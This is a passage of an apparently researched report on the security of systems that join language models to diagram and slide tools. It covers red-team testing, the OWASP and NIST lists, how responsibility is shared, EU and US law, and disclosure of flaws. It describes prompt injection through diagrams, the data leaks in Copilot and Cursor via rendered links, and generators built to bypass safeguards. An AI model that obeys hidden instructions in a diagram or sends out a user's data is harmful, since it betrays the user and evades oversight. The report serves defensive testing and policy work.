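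Clymer and colleagues allow developers to test some safeguards separately. Constant bans would interrupt a red team's work, so during the main test the developer tells members when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second team works out how long it takes to get around a ban. The developer can add the two results together because a ban mostly adds time. Separate testing is much less suitable for a model and a renderer, because the model's output becomes the renderer's input.

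The method has serious limits, most of which Clymer and colleagues acknowledge. They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and some of its assumptions are false, including that safeguards don't change which requests people make. They suggest choosing pessimistic values, but warn that too much pessimism will raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly. The method also works poorly when a few requests can cause serious harm, or when the harm happens before the developer can react. A single phishing deck or a diagram that leaks data can cause harm within minutes, so a direct test of whether the attack works is more useful in these cases than a curve of effort over weeks.

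### Retesting after changes

A test result describes one version of the chain, so the company should rerun the relevant tests when the provider updates the model, the diagram firm releases a new renderer, or someone changes a filter, a security setting or the list of connected tools. After a renderer update, the company should mainly rerun the leak tests and the checks on harmless diagrams. After a model update, it should rerun nearly everything, because the new version may read charts better, refuse differently and write different diagram code.

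Some changes happen outside the company. Jones and colleagues recommend testing a model throughout its life because any newly released model could combine with it in a new way. People also discover and share new bypasses after release, so Clymer and colleagues want red teams to keep working after deployment, with access to whatever methods are circulating. They suggest that rewarding people who report flaws could serve this purpose.

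In their example, the developer commits to fixing the product within one month of evidence that risk is approaching the limit. When they simulated a sudden collapse of all safeguards using their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the limit. They say the one-month period is arbitrary. If a bypass could cause large-scale harm in a few days, a month would be much too slow.

Retests need some old requests and some new ones. Repeating old requests allows a paired comparison with the previous version, but the developer may have trained the model on them, deliberately or not. If the failure rate fell from 30% to 5% on old requests but stayed the same on new ones, that would suggest the developer had fixed only the old examples.

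### What OWASP and NIST ask for

The most directly relevant guidance comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes ranked lists of software risks. In September 2026, it announced a new list for applications built on language models (OWASP, 2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reported that prompt injection is still first, followed by the disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", in which a system can do more than its task requires. In the announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, which backs the community behind the list, said that companies should limit what a fooled agent can reach before it acts.

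Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a software vendor's summary, lists "improper output handling" tenth and last, down from fifth. This risk covers software that passes a model's output to another program without enough checking, as happened when products rendered model-written diagrams with working links and images. The remedy, according to the summary, is to treat all model output as untrusted input to the next system. The ranking covers every kind of application, so a company with a diagram renderer should test this risk early despite its low position.

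OWASP's separate list for agents, published in December 2025, gives EchoLeak as an example of an attacker redirecting an agent's goal (OWASP, 2025). The next entry, tool misuse, covers harm done with legitimate tools. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* lists its causes as unsafe chaining, ambiguous instructions and manipulated tool outputs. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* summarises remedies that include treating all natural-language input as untrusted, giving each tool the fewest permissions it needs, and confirming what the user intended before a high-impact action. A tester can turn each remedy into an end-to-end check. For example, if a diagram tool only needs to draw, an attempt to read the user's mailbox through it should fail.

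*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), focuses more on managing risk across a whole organisation. Its seven objectives run from identifying possible misuse to disclosing how the developer manages it. The draft is mainly for the original developers of powerful models, but it also advises companies that build applications on those models to start from the developer's information about misuse, then give particular attention to reducing risk before release and monitoring afterwards. NIST acknowledges that few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate in real conditions, and that results from simple tests may not hold in more realistic ones.

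NIST is also preparing more specific security controls for systems with tools. Its January 2026 outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), includes a planned volume on single agents and groups of agents, and NIST expects to finish the series in 2027. The project was still in development in October 2026, when NIST renamed it to comply with an executive order (NIST, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*). Companies that connect a model to a diagram tool before the series is finished can use OWASP's lists to decide which failures to look for, but they will have to design the end-to-end tests and set the pass marks themselves.

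## What the makers of each part owe

An end-to-end test can show that a model and a diagram tool fail together, but it doesn't settle who should fix the failure. Four parties may share the work:

- The model provider trains the language model. If it also hosts the model, it runs filters and can ban accounts.
- The maker of the diagram tool decides what the tool will draw and, if it hosts the results, what stays online.
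- The integrator is the firm that joins the model and the tool in one product. It chooses the renderer's settings and which of the user's files the model can read.
- The volunteer maintains an open-source renderer. Volunteers choose its default settings but have no control over the copies that companies build into their own products.

Microsoft was the integrator when Copilot leaked data through Mermaid links. One company may also have several of these roles. Gamma, for example, makes a slide tool and hosts the finished decks.

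### Four tests of responsibility

A harm is foreseeable if a competent maker would have expected harm of that kind. Anyone who hosts public web pages should expect phishing. The developer of a layout program in the 1990s could hardly have expected a language model to write a user's email into a link, but makers of similar products should have expected it since the Copilot and Cursor flaws became public in 2025.

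Control means the maker can do something about the harm. A host can remove a deck within minutes, but a volunteer can't recall a program that people have already downloaded.

The cost of prevention matters because nobody owes unlimited precautions. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is careless if it omits a precaution when:

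B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss. If a precaution makes the accident less likely but doesn't rule it out, P is the reduction in probability. B should include the burden on harmless users, such as a teacher whose safety chart a filter rejects.

The fact that most use of a tool is harmless is a good reason not to ban or cripple it, but doesn't justify ignoring the remaining cases. People create a million or more items on Gamma each day, so even if 99.9% are harmless, at least 1,000 are not.

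*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), a set of amendments to the EU's AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus, includes similar tests. It bans AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. It also bans systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material, if the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards. Providers must allow for people getting around the safeguards, but only in foreseeable ways that need no significant technical modification.

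If someone gets around these precautions, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures. Which measures are reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, since a company that runs a website can do more than one that published a download. Although the ban does not concern flowcharts, it shows how a law can make responsibility depend on the makers' purpose, the misuse they could foresee and the precautions they took, while leaving them free to develop image generators.

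### Three tools compared

The tests give different results for a plain drawing library such as Graphviz, a hosted slide generator, and a generator built to get past safeguards.

| Test | Drawing library | Hosted slide generator | Generator built for bypasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | Misuse is foreseeable only in general terms | Phishing and deceptive decks are foreseeable | Bypassing safeguards is the purpose |
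| Control | Almost none over existing copies | Can remove pages and suspend accounts | Can withhold the tool or restrict access |
| Cost of prevention | Low for safe settings, high for checking content | Moderate | Low, since the maker can decide not to release it |
| Harmless use | Nearly all | Nearly all, but at large volume | Mainly safety testing |

If the library's maker added a filter for harmful labels, the reduction in P would be close to zero, because the code is open and anyone who wants to draw a harmful flowchart can delete the filter. Disabling links and scripts by default, however, takes a few days' work and protects people who never chose to take a risk, including the readers of a shared website.

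Suppose a slide host can scan links and pay staff to review the results for $300,000 a year, including the cost to honest users of delayed pages. The host should do this if it prevents 400 account thefts that would cost victims $2,000 each, a saving of $800,000. But some criminals would move to another service, and if 80% of the thefts happened anyway, the saving would be only $160,000, less than the cost.

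Every host could reason the same way and decide not to scan, which would leave criminals with no reason to move. A rule that binds all hosts solves this problem, because criminals then gain little by switching hosts. This is one of the better arguments for making the duty legal rather than voluntary.

A generator built to bypass safeguards fails the tests because its maker intends the result that makes it dangerous. Most of its legitimate users test models, and the maker can serve them by giving access only to known testers. Similarly, the 2026 amendments' ban on systems that produce child abuse material doesn't prevent lawful red-teaming to check whether a system complies.

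### The case for and against duties on general-purpose tools

A component's maker can often make one change that saves every customer from having to prevent the same problem separately. Suppose 1,000 products include the same renderer, and 300 of the integrators never look at its settings. A loose default would leave all 300 of those products exposed, while with a strict default the only exposed products would be those whose integrators deliberately loosened it.

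The people harmed are also often outsiders. An employee who gives up a password to a fake document never agreed to the slide host's terms and can't choose a safer host, so competition puts little pressure on the host to protect that employee. If the maker has no duty, the victim suffers a harm that the maker could have prevented more easily.

The maker of a general-purpose tool usually can't tell what a diagram is for. A diagram of the steps of a burglary may be for a crime novel or a police training course. Checking would require the maker to read and store private work, including company plans and medical notes. A duty to monitor users would force services that keep no diagrams, such as the hosted draw.io server, to become less private.

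Duties also impose a fixed cost that large companies can absorb but volunteers can't. If liability drove volunteers to abandon their renderers, companies would keep using old copies that no one maintains. A duty to block harmful content would also achieve little when people can easily draw the same diagrams without the tool.

The case for placing duties on makers is strongest for how their software behaves: its default settings, its links and how quickly they repair it. Objections about privacy and free expression apply mainly to duties to judge what people draw. It seems fair to hold every commercial maker responsible for its software's behaviour, but to expect only companies that generate or publish the content to judge it.

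| Party | Should do | Should not have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Test refusals on diagrams as well as typed text, and give customers the results | Choose settings for a customer's renderer |
| Maker of the diagram tool | Ship safe defaults and remove deceptive pages it hosts | Inspect every private diagram |
| Integrator | Test the whole product, restrict links and images, and install updates | Retrain a model it only rents |
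| Volunteer | State known limits, offer a private way to report flaws, and say when maintenance stops | Monitor users or meet a company's deadlines |

The integrator has the most responsibility. It earns money from combining the model with the diagram tool, decides what the model can read, and is often the only party that can compare the request with the finished page. It can also pay for help. A company that depends on a volunteer's renderer could fund a security review, which would be fairer than expecting the volunteer to do one for free.

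### What tool developers say about risk

Researchers who publish diagram generators usually include a short statement about possible harm. These statements are mostly about incorrect diagrams, and some researchers see little risk of any kind.

Shbita and colleagues, who built MermaidSeqBench, had to complete a checklist for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which included a question about their safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. They answered that the question did not apply because they had released only synthetic sequence diagrams and had trained no model. That answer is reasonable for 132 examples about tasks such as uploading documents and customer support, but it covers only their dataset, so a company couldn't rely on it as evidence that a Mermaid generator is safe.

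In OmniDiagram's ethics statement, Yang and colleagues say their use of well-known public models and datasets significantly reduces the risk of harmful output. They add that diagram generation deals with structured and technical data, so the results stay within "professional and non-sensitive domains". That description fits the training examples fairly well, but it doesn't limit what people can ask the released models to draw. A flowchart can set out any procedure, and some of the most dangerous subjects are technical.

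In *TEXT2ARCH*, Garg and colleagues warn that people could produce plausible but incorrect diagrams of critical systems, with consequences for safety or security. They advise users to treat the output as assistance and to have a person check it when the stakes are high. Their results support this advice. On 99 figures with handwritten reference code, their best model averaged 59.4% precision and 44.6% recall for arrows. About four in ten of the arrows it drew had no match in the reference, and it missed more than half of those in the reference. Some mismatches may come from differently worded labels, but an engineer would still need to check such a diagram before trusting it.

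In *PaperBanana-Interact*, Wu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) introduce a system that revises scientific diagrams in response to a user's comments. They warn of "visual hallucinations", pictures that look right but are scientifically wrong. They plan to display a disclaimer and release the software under a special licence. Anyone who used its images in an academic publication would have to disclose this and include a section on the role of AI in the research.

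The licence would help honest readers and reviewers, but it depends on researchers obeying it, and those who fake results won't. Disclosure also doesn't make a diagram correct. When simulated users made one or three requests at a time, the system lost 10% to 13% of its earlier correct changes while carrying out later ones. Authors therefore need to recheck earlier fixes in later drafts.

None of these four risk statements covers what might happen when somebody gives a diagram to another model, although all four teams did this themselves. Shbita and colleagues gave the code of each generated diagram to two judging models. Garg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract code from figures, and Yang and colleagues used a second model to answer questions about rendered diagrams during training. In PaperBanana-Interact, one model criticises each new picture and another summarises the earlier ones for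 the rest of the system. Hidden instructions in a picture could pass through several models before a person noticed them.

The omission is understandable, since these teams set out to measure or improve drawing. But a developer could fix it with two sentences, one warning that labels may contain instructions from an untrusted source and one reporting whether anyone had tested the model's refusals on diagrams. Such a test would be most useful for Yang and colleagues' models, because they read diagrams as well as write them.

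### European law in December 2026

Several EU laws affect diagram tools, but they begin to apply at different times and cover different harms.

| Law | Main effect on a diagram tool | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Model providers document their models and inform integrators | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Providers mark AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, with extra time for older generators |
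| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturers report flaws that attackers are exploiting | 11 September 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Injured people can claim for defective software | 9 December 2026, for products sold after that date |
| AI Act, Article 25 | Suppliers to high-risk systems agree to help with compliance | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | Manufacturers build in security and maintain it | 11 December 2027 |

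The Omnibus set the two dates for Article 25 when it postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants, and the later one to AI in certain products, such as medical devices, that already have their own safety laws.

Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*, the Commission's online version of the amended text). The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the Brussels research centre CERRE, points out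 that the Act therefore applies to suppliers as well as the operators of high-risk systems.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and it adds a diagram tool to show managers how the applicants compare. The company would need a written agreement with the tool's maker, but not with volunteers who publish a renderer under a free and open-source licence, because the article exempts tools and components released that way. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, so the company couldn't use it for an open language model in the same product.

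Most diagram tools will never be part of a high-risk system. For AI in regulated products, the Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude systems intended only for user assistance, convenience or automation. A feature that only draws diagrams to help a nurse operate a medical device would therefore not normally count. Article 25 is useful mostly as a model for ordinary contracts, where an integrator can ask its suppliers for the same information.

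Under the same article, a company that turns someone else's general-purpose AI system into a high-risk one becomes its legal provider. The original provider must then give the company documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A slide service could do so with one sentence in its terms, and the new provider would then have no right to its help under this article.

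Outside high-risk uses, integrators depend more on what model providers must tell them. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give integrators enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limitations, including the kinds of input it accepts. It doesn't specifically require providers to report how often diagrams bypass the model's safeguards. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also carry out adversarial testing. If the model reads images, a thorough test should include flowcharts.

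Open models are a weak point. According to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, a legal commentary from before the Omnibus, the open-source exception frees providers from having to write technical documentation and inform integrators. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, from the accounting firm, adds that a provider from outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. Providers of open models must still comply with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. The exception doesn't cover models that present systemic risk, but small open models don't present it, so they remain exempt even though they had some of the highest bypass rates for flowcharts. An integrator that builds on one may have to do all the testing itself.

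An assistant with a diagram tool generally counts as an AI system in its own right. The AI Act Service Desk explains that an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and forms an AI system because it usually has an interface. Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office generally supervises a system if the same company or group made both the system and its model. National authorities generally supervise a slide service that uses an unrelated company's model. Different regulators could therefore supervise two products with the same weakness.

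**Marking.** Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Under the transition rules in Article 111, the Omnibus gave providers a few extra months, but only for generators already on the market in August 2026. The open-source exemption doesn't remove the marking duty.

How the duty applies to diagram code is less clear. If an image model generates an infographic, its provider must mark the infographic as synthetic content. But Article 50 exempts systems that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. A tool that turns a user's own list into boxes and arrows could plausibly qualify. If a language model generates the steps, the integrator should make sure the finished picture is marked, because a mark in the code may be lost in rendering.

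Users have a separate duty to disclose "deep fakes", which the Act defines as realistic content that people would wrongly take to be authentic. A bar chart with false numbers probably isn't one, though a fabricated microscope image might be.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a security flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must also send a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The Copilot and Cursor diagram flaws probably wouldn't have triggered this duty, because researchers found them and nobody has reported a real attack.

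The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including installed programs such as Cursor and the online processing they depend on. A slide service that people use only through a browser may fall outside it. The Act also excludes volunteers who don't make money from their software. Organisations that support open-source software for commercial use, which the Act calls stewards, have lighter duties and face no fines. A high-risk AI system that meets the Act's security requirements also counts as meeting those in the AI Act, so far as they overlap.

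The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it online. People can claim compensation without proving carelessness if a defect causes them injury, damage to private property or the loss of personal data files. Courts must consider foreseeable use and the effects of other products that people can be expected to use alongside the software, which is relevant to a model joined to a renderer.

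Both the integrator and the maker of a defective component can be liable, but the component's maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product. In a case like Copilot's, the maker of a renderer could argue that clickable links worked as intended and that the integrator should have turned them off. The directive doesn't apply to open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If a company builds such software into its product, the company can be liable for a defect in the software, but the volunteers who supplied it can't.

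The directive would still do little for most of the victims described so far. It covers the destruction or corruption of private data, not its disclosure, so a person whose email leaked through a diagram would have to rely on data-protection law. It also excludes purely financial losses, and companies can't claim under it. An injury caused by a wrong diagram is a harder case, because the directive doesn't treat information as a product. A court would have to decide whether the fault lay in the software or only in the content.

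### American law

American courts would probably apply older rules about products and their parts, including the component-parts doctrine. Under that doctrine, as the American Law Institute set it out in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), the seller of a component is liable if the component is itself defective and causes the harm. The seller is also liable if it substantially participates in building the component into the product, and the combination makes the product defective and causes the harm.

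The styling flaws that Mermaid's maintainers fixed in 2026 look like defects in Mermaid itself, while the Copilot leak seems to come from how Microsoft combined the parts, since Mermaid's links worked as designed. Publishing a renderer for anyone to use is not substantial participation in Microsoft's product. A model provider whose engineers helped a customer connect the model to a diagram tool would be more exposed to liability.

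The maker of a product must sometimes also warn people about parts that others will add. In *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), a case under maritime law, the Supreme Court held that this duty arises when the product requires the part, the maker has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and the maker has no reason to think that users will realise this. By analogy, a diagram tool that works only with a loose renderer setting should come with a clear warning.

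*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested some of these rules on a language model. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component, because Garcia had alleged that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.

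The parties agreed to settle in early 2026, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true and no higher court reviewed the reasoning. Other courts don't have to follow that reasoning. If they did, a diagram that automatically sent data to an outside server would be a fairly clear design problem, while a false claim in a chart would look more like expression. Claims over data leaks would face a further obstacle, because American product liability usually doesn't cover purely financial losses.

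Copyright law offers a rough comparison for tools with both harmless and harmful uses. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), record companies argued that an internet provider was liable because it kept serving customers it knew were infringing copyright. The Supreme Court ruled for the provider, holding that knowing some customers will infringe isn't enough for liability. The provider must intend the infringement, either by encouraging it or by offering a service tailored to it.

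By that standard, a drawing library and an ordinary slide service would avoid liability, and a generator that its maker designed and advertised for bypassing safeguards would not. But the case concerns responsibility for other people's copyright infringement, not whether a product is defective or its maker careless. The standard is also lenient towards hosts. A slide company that ignored a report of a phishing deck would pass because it had knowledge without intent, though it would clearly fail the tests of foreseeability, control and cost. The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter, since a host that learns of illegal content can lose its protection from liability if it doesn't act quickly.

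### Who to tell when a flaw lies between two products

A researcher who finds a leak like Copilot's could report it to the integrator, the renderer's maintainers or the model provider, and each could reasonably reply that its part works as designed. The researcher should normally tell the integrator first, because it can protect users immediately by changing a setting. Adam Logue, for example, reported the Copilot flaw to Microsoft, the integrator, which removed the links.

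The maintainers should hear next if other products are likely to contain the same mistake. Cursor's Mermaid flaw, for example, became public in the same month that Logue reported Copilot's. Maintainers can change a default or add a warning to their documentation even if their code has no bug. The model provider should receive the hidden instructions that worked, so it can train the model to resist them.

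Telling more people before a fix is ready also makes an early leak more likely. If each of n recipients independently has a 2% chance of revealing the flaw, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 10% for five recipients and 64% for 50. It therefore makes sense to tell the few parties that can act, agree on a date, and warn everyone else once the first fix is available. A neutral coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, can help when the companies disagree about whose problem it is.

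From December 2027, EU law will require a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component to report it to whoever maintains the component, including an open-source project, and to share any fix it has written. This duty covers flaws in the component itself, so it may not apply when two sound components are unsafe in combination.

Microsoft took responsibility for the flaw by accepting Logue's report and repairing the product, but it paid no reward because Copilot was outside the scope of its bounty programme. Few researchers can afford weeks of unpaid work, so excluding a new assistant from a programme discourages outside testing just when the company has the least experience with it. The scope often also defines which tests the company permits, so researchers who work outside it may worry about legal action.

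In December 2025, Microsoft announced that critical flaws in any of its online services would qualify for a reward by default, even if the fault lay in third-party or open-source code. This is a better rule for tool chains, though a researcher could still earn nothing for a flaw that Microsoft rates below critical. A company can go further and define scope by the harm, for instance by rewarding reports of any method that uses a stranger's document to send a user's data elsewhere. Researchers then don't have to work out which part is at fault before reporting a problem.
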